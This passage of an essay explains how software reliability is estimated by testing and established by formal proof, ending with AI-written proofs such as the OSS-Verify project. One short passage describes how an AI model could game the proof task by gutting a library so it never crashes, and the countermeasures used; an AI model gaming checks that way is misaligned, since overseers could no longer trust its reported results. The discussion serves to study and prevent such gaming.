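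Part of his answer is that a test checks the people and methods behind a program as well as the program. When a good factory finds a faulty part, it looks for the cause in the production line and corrects it there. Similarly, a team that plans severe tests in advance, and traces each failure to the habit that caused it, gradually makes fewer mistakes of every kind, including in cases it never tests. If a program then passes all its tests the first time, that is good evidence that the team works carefully. Wolfram's machine shows that behavior on the inputs people have tried need not resemble behavior on the rest, but the machine came from a blind search, so its test results could not be evidence of a careful designer.

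Hoare also thought that bugs differ enormously in how often they cause failures. He compared them to two kinds of mosquito: a vicious kind that bites at once, so that people can swat it, and a gentle kind that hardly ever bites. People use even general-purpose programs in very repetitive ways, so the first tests and the first customers expose most of the bugs that matter to them. What remains may be numerous. He imagined a mature system in which users discover 100 new errors a year, each so unlikely that it would recur only once in 5,000 years. That implies about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 errors still in the code. Repairing each one as it appeared would take a thousand years to remove a fifth of them, even if no repair introduced a new bug. Hoare concluded that beyond a certain point both the supplier and the customer do better to leave such errors alone. The arithmetic is an illustration, and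 he asked researchers to find out whether real bugs divide this way. (How much trust a long run without failures deserves is a separate, statistical question.)

The rest of his answer is about how engineers build programs. Teams review designs before anyone writes code. They add checks for situations that should never arise, and they have the system restart quickly when something goes wrong. In some systems, small extra programs search the stored records for implausible entries and reset them to safe values, which lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. Hoare noted that losing a few records this way is acceptable in a telephone exchange but not in air traffic control. He also credited research on proof with helping indirectly, by shaping the programming languages and habits that everybody now used. Two decades later, Cook could still ask Hoare's question in *Software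 quality*, because systems had grown far larger and proof was still uncommon. Cook's explanation is mostly that, for most software, reviews and tests achieve acceptable quality at a much lower cost than proof.

Hoare's account is convincing for a program that people keep using in much the same way, but less so when the use changes, as it did between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5. It is also a poor guide to security, because attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never produce. The OpenBSD bug caused little trouble in ordinary use for 27 years, but anyone who learned which two packets to send could crash a server at will.

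## Estimating how often it will fail

People can measure how often a program fails without knowing how many bugs it has. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or demand in a stated pattern of use. (A demand is an occasion when a system has to act, as when a nuclear reactor needs its emergency shutdown.)

A program that fails on the same inputs every time can still have a failure rate, because the inputs it receives vary by chance. If one in ten thousand of the numbers that people enter into the factorial program is above 20, the program fails on average once in ten thousand uses. For a class of students who never enter a number above 10, the same program has a failure rate of zero.

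### How long a failure-free test must be

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r failures per hour. Its chance of getting through a very short interval of h hours without failing is about 1 − rh. To get through t hours, it must get through t/h of these intervals, and the probability of that is about (1 − rh)^(t/h). As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718.

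Now suppose a tester wants to show that the rate is below r. A system with a rate of exactly r could still pass a test of t hours by luck, with probability e^(−rt). The tester chooses t to keep that probability down to 5 percent:

```
e^(−rt) = 0.05
rt      = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0
t       ≈ 3/r
```

If a system runs for 3/r hours without failing, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below r per hour. This means that a system with a failure rate of r or higher would pass the same test at most 5 percent of the time. The probability that this system's rate is below r may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what else people know about the system.

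For a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure in 10,000 hours, the test takes 30,000 hours, about 3.4 years. For 10⁻⁹ per hour it takes 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Testers can split the hours among copies of the system. With a hundred copies, the first test would take under two weeks, but the second would still take about 3,400 years. These times assume that the system doesn't fail during the test. If the test plan allows one failure, the test takes about 4.7/r hours.

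The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from civil aviation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a requirement that airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, although the requirement formally excluded software faults. This is less extreme than it looks, because a system that just met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

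In the same year Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight and asked how long testers would wait, on average, to see it fail once. With one copy the answer was 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it was 114 years, and the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten. They concluded that testing can't establish rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour. (The same arithmetic determines how many miles an automated car would have to drive.)

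Testing faster than real time helps only some systems. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. A flight control computer reads its sensors ten or more times a second, so there is no idle time to skip. An emergency shutdown system is better suited to faster testing because it seldom has to act. The rule applies to demands as well as hours, so showing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ per demand takes about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure.

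### When the rule does not apply

The 3/r rule holds only if the tests resemble real use, the failure rate stays constant and nobody changes the software.

To meet the first condition, testers have to choose inputs in the same proportions as users will. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, recommend writing down the expected pattern of use, including how likely each step is to follow another, and drawing tests from it at random. Edge cases and fuzzed inputs are good for finding bugs, but hours spent on them don't count toward the 3/r. The result is also only as good as the guess about how people will use the system. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. The alignment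 software in Ariane 5 had a good record on Ariane 4, but that record didn't apply to the new trajectory.

Testers also need an oracle that catches wrong answers as well as crashes, or they will count some failures as successes.

A constant rate is a reasonable approximation for a system that handles each input afresh, but some faults build up over time. A program that counts hundredths of a second in a signed 32-bit number overflows after about 248 days. A thousand copies running for 30 hours each would complete the 30,000 hours needed to support a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, but none would run long enough to overflow. The rate can also depend on what the system is doing. Flight control software is most likely to have a safety-related failure at takeoff or landing, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest a rate per flight instead of per hour.

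Any change to the software, including a repair, undermines the evidence from earlier tests, which is a particular problem for systems that are updated often. A repair may introduce a worse bug than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out by testing except to run the repaired program for a long time. Strictly, the count of failure-free hours starts again from zero after each change.

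### Why removing bugs may barely help

Developers can fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward, but they may still need long tests. With good data, statistical models of this process can predict modest failure rates accurately. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a military-style command and control system. After the 40th failure, at 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After the 130th, at 74,364 units, it was 1,054. The estimate had grown less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold.

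Data that Edward Adams of IBM published in 1984 help to explain this. He studied failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products and sorted the bugs by how often each would cause a failure for a typical user. Cobb and Mills give his results, which average out as follows:

| A bug of this kind causes one failure every | Share of all bugs | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
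| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A program with 1,000 bugs in these proportions would fail about 8.4 times a year. If its developers removed the 616 bugs that cause failures least often, it would still fail about 8.2 times a year. If they removed only the 14 most troublesome ones, the figure would fall to 3.9. As Hoare argued, users tend to run into the troublesome bugs first, so later repairs prevent very few failures. Some repairs also cause new failures. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most of the failures he examined to attempts to fix earlier ones.

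The long intervals, such as 5,000 years, were estimated rather than observed, and they come from one company's products of the 1970s and 1980s. But the rarest group made up between 31 and 35 percent of the bugs in each of the nine products, so the pattern was not limited to one of them.

Cobb and Mills calculated from this table that tests drawn from real use raise the average time between failures about 21 times as effectively as tests designed to cover every path through the code. They were promoting a development method that used such tests. Their calculation also treats all failures as equally bad, which is reasonable for an office program but not for an airliner. A single bug from the rarest group causes one failure in 5,000 years, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If its failures were catastrophic, that rate would be more than twenty times the aviation limit.

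Modules in which testers find many bugs can even be more reliable after release than modules in which they find few. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe two releases of a large commercial system in which almost all the faults found before release were in modules that caused almost no trouble afterwards. Testers may have examined those modules most thoroughly, but Fenton and Neil couldn't check because they had no record of how much each module had been tested.

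Extrapolation does not reach the aviation target in a practical amount of time either. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs one by one from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. They calculated that if this trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The figures for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

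### What a clean record is worth

Most people want to know how likely a system is to keep working, given that it has worked so far. Littlewood and Strigini answered this with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer begins with some belief about how plausible each failure rate is and adjusts it in the light of the test. To represent an observer who knows nothing else, they treated all rates as equally plausible at the start. After t₀ hours without a failure, each rate λ has a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have passed. Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over these weights gives:

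```
∫ e^(−λ(t₀+t)) dλ  ÷  ∫ e^(−λt₀) dλ  =  t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

A system that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, someone would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

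This agrees with the 3/r rule. Under the same starting belief, there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 3/t₀. But a system with a rate of 3/t₀ would have only a 5 percent chance of running for t₀ again without failing.

Littlewood and Strigini conceded that complete ignorance is unrealistic, since an observer usually knows something about the people and methods behind a program. So they asked how confident an observer would already have to be to conclude, after a 1,000-hour test, that the system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer had to put that chance at 46 percent before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

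They also calculated how much confidence a team's track record, which Hoare had counted as evidence, can justify. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. Even this estimate assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity.

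Very reliable software exists, but people usually learn how reliable it is by running many copies for years. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

### Several versions of the same program

Running identical copies of a program does not protect against a bug in it, as Ariane 5 showed. Instead, separate teams can write different programs from the same specification, and a voter can choose the majority answer.

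In theory, this makes failures far rarer. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two particular versions fail on the same run with probability 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹². There are three possible pairs, so the system fails on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of runs. At one run per second, this is about one failure in 10,000 years, compared with about one in twelve days for each version alone. But if all three always fail on the same inputs, the system also fails about once in twelve days.

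John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Their experiment, as Butler and Finelli describe it, ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 percent of the inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99 percent confidence level. Later experiments by other researchers gave the same result.

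One reason is that different people make similar mistakes. Another, which Littlewood and Strigini take from earlier theoretical work, is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version independently fails on 7 percent of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each version then has the failure rate that Knight and Leveson observed, 0.07 percent. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.07 × 0.07 of the inputs, or 49 in a million. Multiplying their overall failure rates gives 0.49 in a million, which is 100 times too low, even though neither team influenced the other. Any mistake in the specification also affects all the versions.

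Littlewood and Strigini accept that a second or third version makes a system more reliable, though by much less than multiplying the failure probabilities implies. It is hard to find out how much less in a particular case. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence predicts that a given pair will fail together once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that if the true figure were once in 10 million, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures. They add that the experiments could yield results only because the programs tested were fairly unreliable, so the findings can discredit the assumption of independence but could never confirm it for a system that hardly ever fails.

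### Adding other evidence

Aviation guidance quoted by Littlewood and Strigini set no numerical limit for software errors, because nobody could measure them with enough confidence, and relied on good practice and documentation instead. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plant designers had to get any further safety from separate mechanisms. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring a failure rate is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a team that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

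Conservative Bayesian inference is a more formal way to combine testing with other evidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a starting belief about every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. In the conservative version, the assessor only has to state one belief, such as "I am 90 percent sure that this program has no bug that can cause a dangerous failure." Many sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the calculation uses the one that gives the least favorable answer.

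If the aim is to show that the rate is below r, the least favorable possibility is that the other 10 percent lies just above r, because a system that is barely too bad has the best chance of passing the test. After t hours without a failure:

```
confidence that the rate is below r = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−rt))
```

This reaches 95 percent when t is about 0.75/r, a quarter of the usual 3/r. For a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the test shrinks from 3.4 years to about ten months. For 10⁻⁹ it still takes 85,000 years. An assessor who is only 50 percent sure at the start needs 2.9/r hours and saves almost nothing. (If the 90 percent statement is merely that the rate is below r/10, the test takes about 0.83/r.)

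The same approach improves on Littlewood and Strigini's even odds. If the assessor starts out 50 percent sure that the program has no dangerous bugs, the chance that it will run without failure for as long again is at least 83 percent, and if the assessor starts out 90 percent sure, the chance is at least 97 percent. The starting belief matters even more over a long future, since a program without dangerous bugs never has a dangerous failure. Even without testing, an assessor who is rightly 90 percent sure that the program has no such bugs can expect at least a 90 percent chance that a whole fleet will never have a dangerous failure. The 10⁻⁹ requirement would give Littlewood and Strigini's 1,000 aircraft about the same chance over 30 years.

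This reasoning depends on the assessor having good reason to be 90 percent sure. Eight successes in eight earlier projects would be enough by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. But we would have to know that those eight programs had no dangerous bugs, and a test of any practical length can't establish that. The assessor needs another kind of evidence, and the strongest candidate is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification.

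## Proving the program correct

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification. The person writing the proof reasons about the program's text instead of running it, so the proof can cover every input at once, much as a mathematician can show that a formula holds for all numbers without trying each one. People make mistakes in long proofs, so they usually give them to a proof checker, a small program that accepts or rejects each step.

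The specification for a single piece of code usually consists of a precondition, which must be true when the code starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. If a user breaks the precondition, the proof doesn't guarantee anything about the result. The OCaml factorial program is correct if its precondition is "n is between 0 and 20" and its postcondition is "the result is the factorial of n".

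Loops are the main difficulty, because a loop may run any number of times and a proof can't cover each pass separately. Instead, the proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that no pass can make false. The invariant therefore remains true after any number of passes.

### Binary search

Binary search looks for a number x in a sorted list. It checks the middle element, discards the half that can't contain x, and repeats this with the other half. Here is the whole program, with its specification and its loop invariant:

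```
precondition:   a[0] ≤ a[1] ≤ ... ≤ a[n − 1]
postcondition:  the result is a position p where a[p] = x,
                or "not found" if x is nowhere in the list

low = 0
high = n − 1
while low ≤ high:
    invariant:  0 ≤ low and high ≤ n − 1, and
                if x is in the list, it is somewhere from low to high
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < x:       low = mid + 1
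    else if a[mid] > x:  high = mid − 1
    else:                return mid
return "not found"
```

Suppose the list is 2, 5, 8, 12, 16, 23, 38 and x is 16. The program looks at position 3, finds 12, and sets low to 4. It then looks at position 5, finds 23, and sets high to 4. At position 4 it finds 16. The proof that this works for every sorted list has four steps:

1. The invariant is true at the start, because the positions from 0 to n − 1 are the whole list.
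2. Each pass keeps it true. Since low is at most high, mid lies between them, so a[mid] exists. If a[mid] is less than x, so is everything before it, because the list is in ascending order. Moving low to mid + 1 therefore discards only elements that can't be x. The same reasoning works in the other direction if a[mid] is greater than x. Otherwise a[mid] equals x, and the program returns the right position.
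3. If the loop ends without returning a position, low is greater than high and there are no positions left between them. By the invariant, x is not in the list, so "not found" is right.
4. The loop does end, because every pass that doesn't find x removes at least one position from the range.

### The bug that the proof missed

Jon Bentley published a binary search with a proof of this kind in the 1980s, in his book *Programming Pearls*. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, a software engineer at Google, pointed out a bug in the program. His own version, in the standard library of the programming language Java, had the same bug for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

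The mistake is in step 2, which claims that mid lies between low and high. That is true of whole numbers in mathematics. But Java normally stores a whole number in 32 binary digits, so the largest it can hold is 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum comes out negative. If the program looks for the largest number in a list of 1.2 billion different numbers, this happens on the fourth pass:

```
low                  1,050,000,000
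high                 1,199,999,999
low + high           2,249,999,999   (too large to store)
what Java stores    −2,044,967,297
mid                 −1,022,483,648
```

The list has no element at a negative position, so the program stops with an error. This can happen only if the list has more than 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) elements, and few people had lists that long in the 1980s. Calculating mid as low + (high − low) / 2 gives the same position without producing a sum that is too large.

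The proof is valid for a machine that can store whole numbers of any size. Trying to prove the program correct for Java would have exposed the bug, because that requires showing that low + high always fits into 32 bits, and it doesn't. A proof checker that accounts for how Java stores numbers would have rejected step 2 for this reason. Adding "the list has at most 2³⁰ elements" to the precondition would also make the original program correct.

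### How much of the proof a person has to write

In model checking, the user describes a system and a property, and a tool explores every state the system can reach. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter by reading it and then writing back the new value. These four steps can happen in six orders, and in four of them both threads read the old value, so the counter goes up by 1 instead of 2. A model checker finds such an order and prints it. Donaldson became convinced of the value of formal methods as a student, when a model checker quickly found a sequence of events that broke a communication protocol. The user doesn't need to know much about proof, but the tool can handle only a limited number of states.

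Other tools work on the program itself, which the user annotates with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, much as in the listing above. The tool turns these annotations into logical conditions and passes them to a solver, a program that tries to prove them automatically. Dafny is a widely used tool of this kind. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a paper by Dafny's developers, concedes that the annotations require logic most software developers have never learned.

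The solver can also be unpredictable. Donaldson says that when a proof fails, the user gets little guidance on what to change, and that just renaming a variable can make a working proof fail. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business and a heavy user of Dafny, reported that code it had already verified failed verification after small edits that seemed unrelated. On its authorization engine, which decides who may access what, the problem grew as the code grew, until it delayed releases.

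In interactive proof, a person writes out the argument in a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), and the assistant checks each step. This method can handle an argument of any complexity if somebody has the time and skill to write it. Donaldson adds that the person never knows how close the proof is to being finished. For example, a minor lemma may turn out to need an extra condition, which then has to be added to every theorem that depends on it.

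### What no tool can do

Mathematicians have proved that no tool can determine, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification.

The simplest case is the halting problem, which asks whether a program eventually stops. Suppose somebody had written halts(p, i), which always correctly reports whether program p stops when given input i. Somebody else could use it to write this:

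```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):  loop forever
    else:            stop
```

This program takes the text of a program p, finds out whether p stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Now give contrary its own text. If halts reports that it stops, it loops forever. If halts reports that it doesn't stop, it stops. Either way halts is wrong, so nobody can write a version of halts that is always right. (Alan Turing published an argument of this kind in 1936.)

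Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to nearly everything people want to know about programs. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no tool can correctly report, for every program, whether the program has that property.

Sorting shows why. Let sort be a correct sorting program. For any program p and input i, one can write:

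```
q(list):
    run p on i and ignore the result
    return sort(list)
```

If p stops on i, then q sorts every list. If p doesn't stop, q never returns anything, so it isn't a sorting program. A tool that recognized every sorting program could therefore solve the halting problem for p and i by examining q, and no tool can do that in every case. The argument works for other properties if a program with the property takes the place of sort. (If a program that never returns anything already has the property, as with "never returns a wrong answer", one uses a program that lacks it instead.)

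Strictly, these results apply to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a tool could in principle examine them all. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, roughly a 1 followed by 2,466 zeros. The number of states also multiplies when parts are combined. Ten parts with ten states each have 10 billion combined states, and twenty such parts have 10 billion times as many. This growth, called state explosion, limits model checkers.

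Toolmakers have found ways to reduce the number of states a tool must check. If ten parts are interchangeable, a tool can treat all 10! (about 3.6 million) rearrangements of them as one case, but if they are connected in a ring, only ten rearrangements are equivalent. Another way is to ignore details that don't matter to the property being checked. Donaldson's tool, GPUVerify, looked for data races in programs that run thousands of threads on a graphics processor. A data race occurs when two threads use the same place in memory, at least one writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. Since a race involves only two threads, GPUVerify examined an arbitrary pair and assumed that the others might have written anything. This made the problem small enough to solve, but caused false alarms for programs that were free of races only because of what the other threads wrote.

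Neither theorem rules out a proof about a particular program. The four steps above prove that binary search stops and gives the right answer, even though no tool can do the same for every program. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues make this point in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023), and add that when a tool can't decide, its users adjust the program, the specification or the proof and try again. The users have a good chance of succeeding, because a programmer who writes a loop normally has a reason to think it will stop, and a proof can start from that reason. Some programs are still very hard to prove things about. For example, if a program searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, proving that it never finds one requires proving the conjecture.

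### What proofs have cost

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs on the machine may do. Donaldson reports that it consists of 8,700 lines of the programming language C. The proofs that this code meets its specification take about 165,000 lines of Isabelle, and with the supporting material the total is about 200,000. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, give the labor as about two person-years to build the kernel and twenty to verify it. At that rate, one person verifies about two lines of C per working day. (Huang and colleagues list 31.2 person-years, presumably because their figure includes more of the work.)

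CompCert, the verified C compiler, needed less proof per line of program. Of its 42,000 lines of Coq, about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define what programs in the various languages mean, and 32,000 are the proof. That is more than five lines of proof per line of compiler, although the Dafny article gives a figure of eight. Larger systems may need disproportionately more proof. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large verification projects which suggests that proof length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved. A statement twice as long would then need about four times as much proof.

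Changing verified software takes further work. When the seL4 team added a feature called reply capabilities to the kernel, repairing the proofs took about a person-year. According to Inc. Russia, Apple has verified a cryptographic library but is cautious about updating it because the audits take so long.

### What people have verified

Huang and colleagues looked for systems that people had both formally verified and put into use. They searched the literature, sent a questionnaire to developers, and ended up with 32. Their list includes compilers, cryptographic libraries, operating systems, aircraft software and a web browser. A selection shows how much the effort varied:

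| System | What it does | What its makers proved | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACL* | Cryptographic library | Correct results, safe use of memory, security | Under 1 |
| Hyper-V | Runs several operating systems on one machine | Correct results, safety | 1.5 |
| CompCert | Compiles C programs | The compiled program keeps its meaning | 6 |
| Dutch tunnel control system | Controls a road tunnel | Forbidden states never occur, required responses do | 8 |
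| SHOLIS | Advises on helicopter landings on ships | Correct results, security, limits on time and memory | 19 |
| iFACTS | Supports British air traffic controllers | No run-time errors, correct results, safe use of memory | Over 50 |
| Sizewell B | Protects a British nuclear reactor | Correct results | 250 |

Huang and colleagues report the effort for 24 of the 32 systems, and 13 of these took two person-years or less. So seL4 is not typical, and a small team can verify a useful program. But the list includes only successes, so it doesn't show how many projects gave up. Huang and colleagues also count a system as deployed if anyone can download it, so some of the 32 may have few users. For commercial systems, they often had to rely on what the makers wrote about their own work.

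What the makers proved also varies. "Correct results" means that the program meets a specification of what it should compute, which may leave out a great deal. Huang and colleagues avoid calling any of the systems "bug-free" because every proof depends on a specification and on assumptions about things like the compiler. (People have found bugs in verified systems.)

### The objection of 1979

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that verification would never do for software what proof does for mathematics. They pointed out that mathematicians often publish proofs with mistakes in them. People come to trust a theorem because others read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which brings mistakes to light. They thought nobody would do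 this for the proof of a program, because such a proof would be enormously long and very dull.

They also had practical objections, which Donaldson quotes. Real programs are full of patches and improvised additions, unlike the tidy examples in research papers. Programs also keep changing. A fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important program if it stayed the same, but they saw no reason to think a changed version would be any easier to verify than the original.

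Their figure of two or three years was optimistic, judging by seL4. They were wrong that verifying a changed version is no easier than verifying the original, since the new feature in seL4 took about a twentieth of the original effort. Still, few software companies could spend a person-year on proofs each time they added a feature, so the objection held in practice. The untidiness of real programs was also a serious obstacle. The makers of seL4 and CompCert developed the proofs alongside the programs, which is not possible for the huge amount of software that already exists.

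The social argument has held up less well. Few people will ever read 200,000 lines of Isabelle, but they don't need to, because a proof checker checks them mechanically. People need to examine only the statement that the proof establishes, the assumptions behind it, and the checker.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that about a day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. They had run several independent proof checkers on it, two of which have been proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Nobody could have read 17 million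 lines in a day, so people trusted the result without the slow reading that De Millo and his colleagues thought essential. Trusting the proof is different from understanding it, and Alpöge himself wrote that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

But this is an unusually favorable case for machine checking. The Riemann Hypothesis is a short statement that mathematicians have studied for more than 160 years, so experts could check that the Lean version had the same meaning. Most programs have no such statement of what they should do, so someone has to write one.

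### Proofs written by AI

AI models are well suited to interactive proof even when they are unreliable, because the proof checker rejects any wrong step and the model can try again. The article on Dafny describes a tool that uses a language model to suggest missing annotations. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert at the verification company Galois was surprised to find that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps by itself, although it still needed him as a "project manager". Donaldson thinks the best models of late 2025 were a clear step forward. With their help, he proved a sizable theorem in Lean, which he had never used before.

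The largest test of formal verification on ordinary software so far is OSS-Verify, which Anthropic carried out with the verification company Theorem. The primary report is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). The project used 123 open-source libraries that Google already tested through OSS-Fuzz. Their developers had not written them to be proved correct, so they are a good test of the claim that real programs are too untidy to verify.

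Instead of writing a specification for each library, the project reused its fuzz harnesses. A fuzz harness is a short program that takes the random bytes from a fuzzer and passes them to the library. Lim and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds checks that turn misuse of memory and other undefined behavior into crashes.
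2. Software generates a theorem from this program and from mathematical models of the processor and of Linux. In essence, the theorem states that the program finishes without crashing for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's proof checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and then has to prove the theorem for the repaired version.

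An AI model could cheat at the last step by rewriting the library so that it does nothing and therefore never crashes. To discourage this, the project penalized repairs, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affected, and logged all repairs for auditing.

Claude produced proofs for 239 harnesses. The proofs are typically about 600,000 lines each, and Smith (2026) puts the total at 180 million in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Claude also found hundreds of bugs in libraries that fuzzers had already tested. According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина, one bug in an image decoder appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers would be unlikely to reach it because they mostly try small inputs that run quickly.

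These results considerably weaken the practical objections of 1979, because Claude handled untidy existing code and could write a new proof after changing it. Anyone who doubts Anthropic's claims can run the Rocq checker on the published proofs, though Lim and colleagues could find public proofs for only 32 of the libraries.

But the theorems cover less than the phrase "123 verified libraries" implies. Lim and colleagues point out that a fuzz harness usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, so the proof covers only that order. Their example is a small invented library for reading data in pieces. Its harness opens whatever data the fuzzer supplies, reads up to 64 bytes once, and closes it. A proof that this never crashes would be correct. But the library compares each request with the total length of the data instead of what is left, so a program that opens 64 bytes of data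 and reads 40 bytes twice runs 16 bytes past the end.

Lim and colleagues also found that, in the 29 libraries they studied, a harness called on average only 22.1 percent of the functions available to other programs. For cJSON, a library for reading a common data format, the figure was 6.5 percent. They used AI agents to build broader harnesses that call the functions in any permitted order, which raised the average to 89.3 percent, and fuzzing with these harnesses exposed new bugs. They are promoting their own method, so they have an interest in the comparison. They also released the broader harnesses as challenges for others to prove. These proofs will be harder because they need invariants that hold after any number of calls.

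The project also included a more ambitious proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format. The standard specifies what the code should compute, so the proof rules out wrong answers as well as crashes. Most libraries have no standard this precise.

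Cost is harder to judge. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, a job that had earlier taken three people five months. But the report is second-hand, and the researcher who developed the tool has since joined a company that sells automated verification. Lim and colleagues list the cost of generating proofs among the aspects of OSS-Verify that still need improvement.

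### What AI makes easier

Donaldson divides the obstacles to verification into four problems of scale, and he expects AI to help with three of them. The first is the size of proofs, which AI can write and a proof checker can check. AI can also build much of the supporting software needed to apply a method to a real programming language, which researchers have often been unwilling to do. Finally, it can help teams by teaching newcomers, reducing the expertise they need, and repairing proofs after changes. If proof repair becomes largely automatic, he thinks the fact that programs keep changing will be a much weaker objection to verification.

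Donaldson doubts that AI can do much about the fourth problem, the limits of fully automatic tools. A language model can't reduce the number of states in a system or solve the halting problem. It may still help in small ways, for example by adjusting annotations until a solver accepts a proof that a small edit had broken. He is more hopeful about using AI to find proofs. That is also intractable in general, but he suspects that writing a proof is more like programming than like solving the hardest cases of such problems. He has public funding to build verified software with AI, so he has a stake in being right, but verification has disappointed him before.

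Proving a program correct with AI still requires knowing what to prove. Anthropic tested this by giving its model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs, violations of rules the software should follow. In one method, the model tried to write informal proofs that the code was correct and looked for places where they failed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that it found 8 of the 21 bugs when it had to work out the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules. Recent Claude models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code, so the 8 may be too high. The test suggests the model was much better at checking a stated rule than at discovering which rule mattered.

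Inc. Russia quotes June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run a verification company, warning that letting AI write the specifications as well can give developers a false sense of security. A proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so Donaldson recommends that people review specifications carefully and test them, including by fuzzing.

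## Checking what a proof leaves out

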